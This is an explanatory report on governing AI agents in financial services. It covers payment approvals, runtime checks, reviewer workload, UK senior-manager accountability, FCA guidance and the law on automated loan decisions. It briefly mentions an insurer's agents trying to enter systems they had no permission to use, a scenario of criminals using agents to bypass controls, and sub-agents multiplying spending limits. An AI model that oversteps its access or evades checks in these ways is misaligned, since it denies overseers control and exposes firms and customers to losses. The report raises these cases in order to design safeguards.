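For larger sums, the firm might require two approvals. If each manager misses 20% of bad payments and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second manager trusts the first instead of checking, 20% will still get through. To keep their judgments independent, the firm could hide the first manager's decision until the second has decided.

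Approvals also depend on who can create an approver. The Board describes a new scenario from a British industry group's library of disasters for financial firms to rehearse. In it, criminals use AI agents to bypass a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts. With two such accounts, they could propose a payment and approve it themselves. Changes to the list of approvers or the rules in the repository therefore need at least as much protection as a large payment.

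### Why the approval must match the payment exactly

The manager approves the payment at 10:00, and the agent is due to send it at noon. At 11:00 an email arrives, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details, and the agent updates its records. If the system has recorded only that the manager approved "the software invoice", the agent sends $48,000 to the account given in the email.

To prevent this, the approval should cover the exact amount, payee and account. The system can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any of these details changes, and store it with the approval. Just before the money leaves, it calculates the hash again and sends the payment only if

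hash(details approved) = hash(details about to be sent)

The new account number produces a different hash, so the approval no longer works and the manager receives a fresh request.

Each detail in the approval guards against a different error. If the approval didn't specify the amount, the agent could add a $4,000 support fee that it found in another document. If it didn't specify the payee, the agent could pay a company with a similar name. Even an innocent correction should need a new approval, because the software cannot reliably tell it from a fraudulent one.

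An agent can pay twice even when each payment matches the approved details. If the bank is slow to confirm a payment, the agent may conclude that it failed and send it again, with the same amount, payee and account. Each approval should therefore work only once. It should also expire after a short time, since the company might cancel the contract or the supplier might appear on a sanctions list after approval.

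The manager must also see the right details, so the request should take them directly from the payment instruction, not from the agent's summary of it. Otherwise the manager might read one account number and approve a payment to another.

European Union rules have required a similar link for most online payments since 2019. The code a customer uses to authorise a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. The rules protect customers paying through a bank, but the same method works for a manager approving an agent's payment.

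If the original invoice listed the forger's account, the details will match exactly and the system will send the money there. The phone call therefore matters more than the hash for a new supplier, while the hash matters more for changes made after the call.

### Where to install the check

A firm can install a runtime check like this in two main ways. In the first, the check sits between the agent and the payment system, and only the check holds the credentials needed to pay. In the second, the agent holds the credentials, and its software requests approval from the check before using them.

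The second way is easier to add to an existing agent, but it fails if the agent doesn't ask. The life insurer's agents tried to enter systems they had no permission to use, so a firm should assume that an agent under attack might also try to pay without asking. The first way also fits the Board's advice to keep agents away from payment systems, but it makes the check a single point of failure, since no payments go out while it is down. A delay is usually the better risk, because if payments went through whenever the check was down, an attacker could get them through by disabling it.

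### What the check catches and what it misses

A runtime check, like the order limits that Knight Capital lacked, is good at stopping actions that break a clear rule, whatever led the agent to propose them. The engine's rules also stay the same until someone changes them, so the firm can test them with the same payment 100 times and expect the same answer, which it cannot expect from the agent.

The check is much weaker against an action that is permitted but unwise. If an existing supplier sends a $9,000 invoice for work it never did, the payment goes through because the payee is familiar and the amount is small. The agent might also move $20 million of spare cash between approved banks and lock it up for a year, even though the insurer will need it for claims in a week. A minimum-cash rule could prevent that, but only if someone had thought to write one. Many of a treasurer's decisions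 depend on judgement that nobody has written down as a rule.

Small payments can also add up. If the dishonest supplier sends five invoices of $9,600 instead of one for $48,000, each is small enough to go through automatically, and the insurer loses the same amount without anyone having to approve it.

A limit on each supplier's running total helps. If a person must approve any payment that takes a supplier's monthly total above $25,000, the first two invoices, totaling $19,200, go through, and the third stops because it would bring the total to $28,800. If the false invoices came from many approved suppliers, only the daily limit would catch them. On a day with no other payments, 15 invoices totaling $144,000 would go through before the sixteenth reached a person.

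A limit on a running total is hard to enforce when an agent proposes several payments at once. Suppose the agent has already paid $135,000 today and proposes two payments of $9,600 at the same time. If the engine checks each one separately, it calculates a total of $144,600 both times and approves both payments. The actual total is then $154,200, which exceeds the limit. To prevent this, the engine has to reserve the first amount before it checks the second.

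The total must also cover every agent that can spend the same money. Ramasamy S points out that a chain of low-risk steps can produce a high-risk action, and argues that sub-agents must inherit the original agent's limits. If an agent with a $150,000 daily limit could create three sub-agents, each with its own $150,000 limit, the four together could spend $600,000 a day without asking anyone.

According to Rajah & Tann, the engine also evaluates only actions that the firm has brought within its scope. A firm might include payments but forget the supplier database. An agent could then replace a supplier's account number without a check, since editing a record moves no money. If an employee later pays that supplier by hand, the payment goes to the wrong account without passing through the engine. A careful firm would start with everything the agent has permission to do and decide which actions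 can safely go unchecked.

### How many requests a person can handle

Sending a doubtful action to a person helps only if that person has time to examine it. Stephen T warned the Board that a high volume of requests can wear approvers down. A firm that adds a trigger after every incident may end up with worse decisions, as a simple calculation shows.

Let c be the cost of one review, p the share of payments that are wrong, and d the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches. If the firm would lose the whole amount of a wrong payment, a review is worth its cost when the amount is above

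c / (p × d)

If a review costs $8 of a manager's time, 0.5% of payments are wrong and the manager catches 70% of the wrong ones, reviews save more than they cost for payments above about $2,300. On those assumptions, the insurer's $25,000 trigger looks far too high. But lowering it to $2,300 would send the manager many times more requests. If the manager then caught only 10% of wrong payments, the break-even payment would rise to $16,000. Most of the extra reviews would cost more than they save, and the manager would also be worse at spotting the large frauds that the $25,000 trigger was meant to catch.

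The amount of a payment is a poor trigger on its own, because a new payee or a changed account is a better sign of fraud than a large payment to a supplier the firm has used for ten years. A firm could have its agent ask about every new account, however small the payment, and ask less often about familiar ones. This is probably the most useful way to read the Board's advice that triggers should be based on risk.

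SAFR's premise, that agents act too fast for people to check everything, supports keeping requests few. If the engine settles the clear cases, the manager can spend ten minutes on the unclear ones. This depends on the rules each firm writes, and SAFR cannot stop a cautious compliance department from sending everything to a person.

Firms also need a way to tell whether approvers are still paying attention. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention when the agent is usually right. The time spent on each request is a better indicator, because nobody can check a contract in four seconds, but a long time doesn't prove careful review, since the approver may have been away from their desk.

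A more direct test is to plant false requests among the real ones. Airports test security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags. The insurer could create 20 payment requests whose account numbers do not match the contract and count how many the manager rejects. If the manager rejects eight, the best estimate of d is 40%. With so few tests, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, but even the top of that range is below the 70% the firm had assumed.

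The firm has to make sure a planted request can never become a real payment, even if the manager approves it. It should also vary the faults, because a manager who learns that the tests always involve account numbers may check those carefully and stop asking whether the company ordered the software.

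## Britain's senior managers: personal accountability for what agents do

The treasury manager in the Singapore example is accountable for approving one payment. In Britain, a senior executive would also be personally accountable for how approvals are set up, including which payments reach a person and whether that person has time to check them. A separate set of rules, the Consumer Duty, makes the firm responsible for how its retail customers fare. Both the accountability rules and the Consumer Duty predate AI agents, and the British authorities have chosen to apply them to agents unchanged. American bank regulators, by contrast, left agents out of their model guidance.

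### How the senior managers regime works

The senior managers regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, such as the chief executive or the chief risk officer, and each manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the areas they answer for. Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

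To hold a manager responsible for a firm's breach, the regulator has to show that

1. the firm broke a rule,
2. the manager was responsible for the part of the business where it happened, and
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

Parliament first passed a rule requiring managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped it in 2016. The regulator now has to prove that they did not, and it is supposed to judge them by what they could have known at the time.

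The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second route through the regulators' conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively. In principle, a regulator could therefore act over a badly controlled agent even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

The most useful precedent is the bank TSB's move to a new conventional computer platform, run by a sister company, in April 2018. After the move, many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The bank itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's word that its agent is safe would be in a similar position.

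### What the Consumer Duty requires

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), this includes avoiding foreseeable harm, giving customers the information they need and supporting them in pursuing their financial objectives.

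An agent can follow the firm's instructions exactly and still put the firm in breach. For example, an agent told only to find the best interest rate may lock up the savings of someone who is about to buy a house, and the firm could have foreseen this.

The duty does not guarantee every customer a good result. A customer who understood the risk of an investment and then lost money may have no grounds for complaint. The duty falls on the firm, but the conduct rules also require senior managers and other staff to act to deliver good outcomes. Who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person depends largely on payments law, which is covered in the section on agents that pay on a customer's behalf.

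### The Mills Review and its five roles

In January 2026 the FCA launched a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), drew on 140 written submissions and came out in July. It sorts uses of AI by what is left for the human to do.

| Human role | How the work is divided | Example |
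|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | The human and AI plan and act together | They compare savings products, and the human refines the search |
| Consultant | AI leads and recommends, and the human gives guidance and decides | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts an action, and the human authorises the key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval |
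| Observer | AI acts continuously within agreed limits, and the human monitors the results | AI carries out transfers and logs them for review |

The human can be a customer or an employee. Oversight changes most when that person moves from approver to observer, because they stop deciding on each action and instead set limits beforehand and look at results afterwards. Mills associates the observer role with the deepest risks to consent, accountability and redress. The review does not predict that every use will reach the observer stage, and it expects more automation where a task is routine and easy to reverse.

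British banks have mostly started with customer products that have little autonomy. In 2025 Starling gave customers a tool for asking questions about their own spending, which moves no money. NatWest began working with OpenAI that year to improve its chatbot, Cora. Lloyds announced a more ambitious assistant for its app, planned for 2026, to help with spending, saving and investing and to pass customers to human specialists. With such an assistant, the customer is an approver if it prepares a transfer and waits for consent, and an observer if it has permission to make the transfer itself.

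Firms also tend to leave decisions to people when they use agents internally. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 respondents to a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part.

Mills made seven priority recommendations to the FCA:

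- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that do not
- strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole financial system
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt regulatory frameworks
- expand the AI Lab, where firms test AI with the FCA's help
- lay the foundations for agentic finance
- build AI tools that help the FCA's own supervisors spot problems across many firms
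- develop a trusted public-interest AI service that helps people manage money

The FCA took up the first six and decided to build on existing work instead of creating the public service.

Mills concluded that the overall framework was sound and kept both the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty. No firm had argued for changing the accountability model, though many were working out how to keep complying as they automated more. The third recommendation allows for adjustment, and A&O Shearman expects clarification of how the two regimes apply to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026).

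One of Mills's examples doesn't fit personal accountability well. If enough customers have agents that constantly move their savings to the best rate, the combined flow could change how banks price savings accounts. Every manager might have acted reasonably, and no manager's statement of responsibilities covers the whole market. Mills therefore wants the FCA to monitor the system as well as individual firms.

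### What the FCA published in October and November 2026

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 short case studies of good and poor practice, covering consumers, governance and resilience. The FCA had promised them in March, in response to a recommendation from Parliament's Treasury Committee. They create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses, and the FCA intends to update them.

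The FCA has notable reservations about keeping a human in the loop. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), manual review can turn into box-ticking and give a firm false comfort without fixing the underlying problem. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that a firm that relies on people to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses it. In terms of the formula p × m, the firm should try to reduce p, the agent's error rate, rather than rely only on reviewers to keep m low. A reviewer who catches 40 errors a week is doing a good job, but those errors are also evidence that the agent needs fixing.

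Mills had reached much the same view in July, warning that oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Firms therefore have to decide where approval is necessary, what reviewers see and how to record their challenges.

The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their AI agents. A manager can hardly take reasonable steps to control an agent they don't know exists. To be useful, each entry would need to include at least the agent's task, permissions, model version and named owner, and how to switch it off. The inventory will still miss tools that staff use without telling anyone.

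The FCA considers it good practice for each senior manager to be accountable for AI in their own area and to take responsibility for its risks from the design stage, Mondaq reports. Senior managers need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to challenge the people who are. This helps settle who answers for an agent whose work crosses several departments. If responsibility isn't clearly assigned, the head of savings could blame the head of technology, who could blame the chief risk officer.

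According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms made the basic mistake of deploying AI before deciding who was in charge of it, which left them no clear way to escalate risks. Others accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, which is similar to what went wrong at TSB.

In November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the agent or bought it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress.

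### A savings agent that goes wrong

Suppose a bank offers an agent that moves customers' spare cash between the bank's own accounts, with their advance permission. It makes 10,000 transfers a day. (All figures here are invented.) Then the vendor updates the model, and the agent starts treating a one-year fixed account as if customers could withdraw from it at any time. For ten days, 8% of its transfers go into that account by mistake. By then, 8,000 customers have had an average of £6,000 locked up, or £48 million in total.

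The fixed account pays 4.5% and the ordinary one 3.5%, so the average customer will earn an extra £60 over the year. A manager who watches only average returns would see an improvement. But perhaps 400 of the 8,000 customers will need the money within the year for a tax bill or a house deposit, and the agent has harmed them.

The first two things the regulator must show look fairly easy to prove here. Vendors often update models, so the bank could have foreseen that an update might change the agent's behaviour. If the statement of responsibilities for the head of savings includes the agent, the second point is clear as well. The case then depends on what that person did beforehand.

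| Possible step | What it would have done here |
|---|---|
| Block transfers into accounts with withdrawal limits unless the customer confirms separately | Stopped all 8,000, if the check was outside the agent |
| Test the agent on customers with different needs, including some who will soon need cash | Shown whether the agent considers access to money |
| Require notice of model updates and repeat the tests each time | Probably caught the fault before any transfer |
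| Check a random sample of transfers every day | Probably found the fault on the first day |
| Name someone who can stop the agent at once, and rehearse it | Limited the harm after the discovery |

The sample can be small. If a reviewer checks 50 transfers a day, the chance that at least one of them is faulty is

1 − 0.92^50 ≈ 98%

At four minutes per transfer, the review takes under three and a half hours. If the reviewer recognises only half of the faulty transfers, the chance of finding one on the first day is still about 87%. If that happens, the bank would have to put things right for around 800 customers instead of 8,000.

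Now suppose the head of savings had relied on a human in the loop, a single employee who approved every transfer. Even at one minute each, 10,000 transfers a day would take 167 hours to review, so one person couldn't have checked them all. The head of savings could have worked this out without knowing anything about language models, and a regulator would surely ask why nobody did.

Asking customers to approve each transfer might not have helped much either. Most people offered 4.5% instead of 3.5% would tap "yes" unless the request made clear that they could not withdraw the money for a year.

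Reasonable steps need not be perfect. The head of savings would have a good defence if he or she had insisted on the block and the daily sample, but the block failed because of an error in the list of fixed accounts. The bank would still have to release the money and compensate anyone who had lost out.

The defence also depends on records of what the manager asked and was told. TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain* points out that a senior manager can be responsible for an outcome without having the evidence to understand how it happened. Its author works for UiPath, which sells software for tracking such workflows, but the point is sound.

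### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators, warned in January 2026 that Britain's "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance could seriously harm consumers and the financial system. It asked for clearer guidance on consumer protection and on senior managers' responsibilities.

Managers themselves have the strongest reason to want clearer duties. "Reasonable steps" has no fixed meaning for AI agents, so a manager may learn what was reasonable only when the regulator investigates. Cautious managers might respond by refusing useful agents or adding pointless approvals, while careless ones might take the lack of detail as permission.

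According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. The main reason for avoiding detailed rules, given in his June speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), is that AI evolves faster than traditional regulation.

The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* likewise favours the current approach over new regimes for AI. The government thinks the remaining problem is how to make the regulators' support accessible, consistent and practical.

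Industry broadly agrees. In its *Response to call for views* (2025), UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wanted to discuss with regulators how existing frameworks apply to agents. It also saw merit in reviewing some payments rules and in asking whether the rules on financial advice can adapt. No firm asked Mills to change the accountability model, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since firms and their managers would carry any stricter duty.

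The October examples only partly meet the committee's request. They help clarify who should own an agent's risks and how much that person should understand. But they leave each firm to judge what is proportionate, so a manager who follows them cannot be sure of having taken reasonable steps.

The general test is probably still the right one, because a tool that answers questions about spending needs far fewer controls than an agent that moves savings. The FCA could make the test more predictable without new legislation by working through a few realistic cases. For the savings agent, it could set out which controls it would expect before a bank stops asking customers to approve each transfer.

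### Enforcement so far

Neither regulator appears to have sanctioned a senior manager over AI as of early December 2026, but lawyers expect cases to come. *AI regulation in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, July 2025) predicted that such cases would arise from breaches of existing obligations, and listed failures of governance and oversight first. In *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, Davidson (2026) reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA was ready to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 firms.

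The FCA may also hear about problems sooner. It wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A faulty model update that a bank caught just before it reached customers might count as a near-miss.

The lack of sanctions so far is weak evidence that managers are controlling their agents well. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failed migration, and most banks have used agents for much less time than that.

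## Loan decisions: the right to a human reviewer, and whether reviewers help

Britain's rules for senior managers determine who answers to the regulator when an agent treats customers badly, but they do little for an applicant who wants a person to review the agent's refusal of a loan. European and British data protection law can give applicants the right to that review. American law entitles them to reasons for the refusal but not to a human reviewer. The value of this right depends on whether reviewers correct mistakes, which researchers have tested with professional lenders.

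### The European rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Under the exceptions listed in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a lender can automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender relying on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. A human reviewer then gets involved only after a refusal, and only if the applicant asks.

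A lender's refusals still count as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on each one, under guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2017. The guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

Applicants also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse to answer.

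### When a credit score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the agency makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends it to banks. After a lender refused an applicant known as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

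The Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The dispute was over whether a credit score is itself a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit. The Court held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". Had the Court of Justice held otherwise, the applicant's protection would have had a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have had to.

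According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling also makes Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never objects. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that the scores counted as decisions even where bank staff took part, because staff nearly always followed them. A high agreement rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, so a lender that wants to show its staff make the decisions needs records of what they looked at besides the score, and of cases where this changed the result.

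### Newer EU rules on oversight

The EU AI Act regulates the scoring system itself. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design these high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article does not require a person to approve each loan.

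The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it will be hard to judge whether an overseer has shown this bias, because doing so requires knowing the right answer. Oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and people disagree about what is fair. For example, the provider might aim for equal approval rates for men and women, while the lender wants to treat applicants with the same finances alike. An override that corrects a bias by one of these standards may introduce a bias by the other.

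These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists credit scoring as one of those systems.

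The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most unsecured consumer loans up to €100,000. If a lender uses automated processing for all or part of a creditworthiness assessment, the applicant can ask for an explanation, put their case and request a review. A lender therefore cannot avoid these rights by having an employee approve each refusal.

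### The United States: reasons but no reviewer

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. "Income too low for the amount requested" may be specific enough, but telling applicants only that they missed the required score is not. An AI agent can choose the reasons and send the refusal letter without anyone at the lender reading it.

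The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Its summary of *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the rules on reasons for refusal. The software company dotData also states in *AI in Lending* that the duty to explain is unchanged and that a complex model does not excuse vague reasons.

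The change on disparate impact does affect oversight, because while the new rule stands, US lenders have less legal reason to check the pattern of an agent's refusals. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral works against a protected group. For example, an agent that marks down applicants for gaps in employment may refuse more women than men without anyone intending it. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not cover such cases, although intentional discrimination remains illegal. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit that seeks to overturn the rule.

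California's new rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. They will probably do little for most loan applicants, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers.

### Britain since February 2026

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender can now automate a refusal that meets none of the old exceptions, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health information.

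In return, the lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond to it, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published draft guidance in March. Its chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, the period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The lender has a month to act on a challenge, and up to two more if the case is complex, by which time an applicant who needs the loan to buy a house may have lost the purchase.

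The ICO distinguishes this intervention, which follows a decision, from human involvement, which comes before it. Another chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where they can still affect the result
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
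- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

This applies to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated.

If a human is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant loses the right to these safeguards. The ICO accepts in *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about hiring, that employers may choose between involving a human and providing the safeguards. A lender that chose to involve a human could give an applicant one mediocre review before refusing the loan, and the applicant would have no right to another under these provisions. The Consumer Credit Directive closes this gap in the EU, but it does not apply in Britain.

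According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 55% of the AI applications at UK financial firms in 2024 involved automated decisions, but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. For most of the others, the legal position depends on what the person involved actually does. Many British lenders will therefore have to decide which rules apply to them.

The guidance will feed into a statutory code, which is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In October the ICO also asked businesses for evidence on AI agents. Its director of technology regulation warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

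### At which step an agent decides

Suppose an online lender's agent handles an application for a €12,000 car loan. The applicant earns €3,000 a month, of which €900 is freelance income paid into a second account. The agent overlooks that account, calculates an income of €2,100 and produces a score of 540. The lender's cutoff is 580, so the agent sends a refusal.

| Step | Is it a decision under EU or UK law? | What a person could do |
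|---|---|---|
| Gather documents | Usually not | Notice that the second account is missing |
| Calculate the score | Yes in the EU, if the lender relies on it strongly | Compare the score with the documents |
| Apply the cutoff | Yes | Overturn the refusal |
| Send the refusal | No, but the decision now affects the applicant | Stop the letter, the last chance for involvement |
| Receive a complaint | No, the decision has already been made | Review the case again |

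If the lender argued that an employee chose the cutoff and the agent only applied it, the argument would probably fail. The ICO accepts that a system applying a simple rule makes no decision of its own, as when a shop accepts only certain payment cards, but the 540 comes from evaluating the applicant's personal data. Having an employee upload the documents or design the system would not help either.

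The first step can also amount to a decision. If the agent cannot read a payslip and closes the application as incomplete, the applicant gets no loan, even though the agent never calculated a score. A lender that sends its reviewers only low-scoring applications would miss this case.

A reviewer is not meaningfully involved if they see "540, refuse" and click "approve", but clearly is if they open the application form, notice that it gives an income of €3,000, and ask about the missing €900 before the letter goes out. But an agent's summary may leave out the form. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit agent that stops before the decision and gives the reviewer its prediction, the lender's policy, the explanation and the financial analysis as separate pieces of evidence. This makes such a discrepancy easier to find if the reviewer has time to look.

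### What 1,411 professionals did with fair and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a three-stage experiment to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 to serve as applicants whose reliability they could measure. Acting as borrowers, these people received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They could return any amount of this to the lender, and returned 108 on average. Acting as employees, they added up numbers for five minutes.

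The team then trained AI models to predict who would be among the best 30% at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. Both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and for each characteristic. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

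The warning made no detectable difference. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

The advice still influenced participants' choices. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. Participants' own preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

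Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, and their results support this. But participants ignored the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, so often that they probably discriminated against women less than the AI would have alone. They ignored good advice just as readily. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on reviewers to remove a bias, but it is not evidence that a lender would treat applicants more fairly without them.

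The experiment also differed from real lending. Keeping €4.30 in a game has no legal consequences, and generosity affects repayment as much as reliability does. Participants compared two people instead of approving or refusing one, and had no documents to check for mistakes like the missing freelance income. The researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

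Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain the results. The interviewees tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, letting them justify their overrides, and monitoring the results of the person and the AI together.

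### What made reviewers better or worse

Showing real loan evaluators the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation improved their decisions in a field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*. Tian Lu, who worked on the study, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that evaluators who saw the reasons did not disagree with the algorithm much more often than those who did not see them, but chose better cases in which to disagree. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose reasons seemed to contradict each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a few cases, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

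The participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment also saw explanations and gained nothing from them. One possible reason is that they had only six characteristics to consider, all of which the AI had already graded, while Lu's evaluators could compare the algorithm's reasons with a real case.

Reviewers may also avoid explanations of an AI's recommendations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants judged real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI that predicted defaults. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or applicants who were not white, participants were more likely to override it, even where its recommendation would have made the most profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were presented as purely financial or left out the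 applicants' demographics. A bank that rewards loan officers only for repayment may therefore discourage them from looking for discrimination.

Reviewers can also improve decisions when they have information the AI lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese small-business lender that fully automated its decisions in 2021 but brought loan officers back in 2023 because the AI was refusing too many applicants. An officer now meets each applicant online for about half an hour, sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision.

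On the loans they approved in 2024, the officers did about as well as the AI's terms would have. Their decisions earned more in 52% of cases but less on average, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Results varied widely. Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower was facing a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the applicant personally, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding late on a Friday, when they might have been trying to meet a weekly target. Complicated applications and fatigue also made their decisions worse, and together explained more of the variation than personal connections and targets did.

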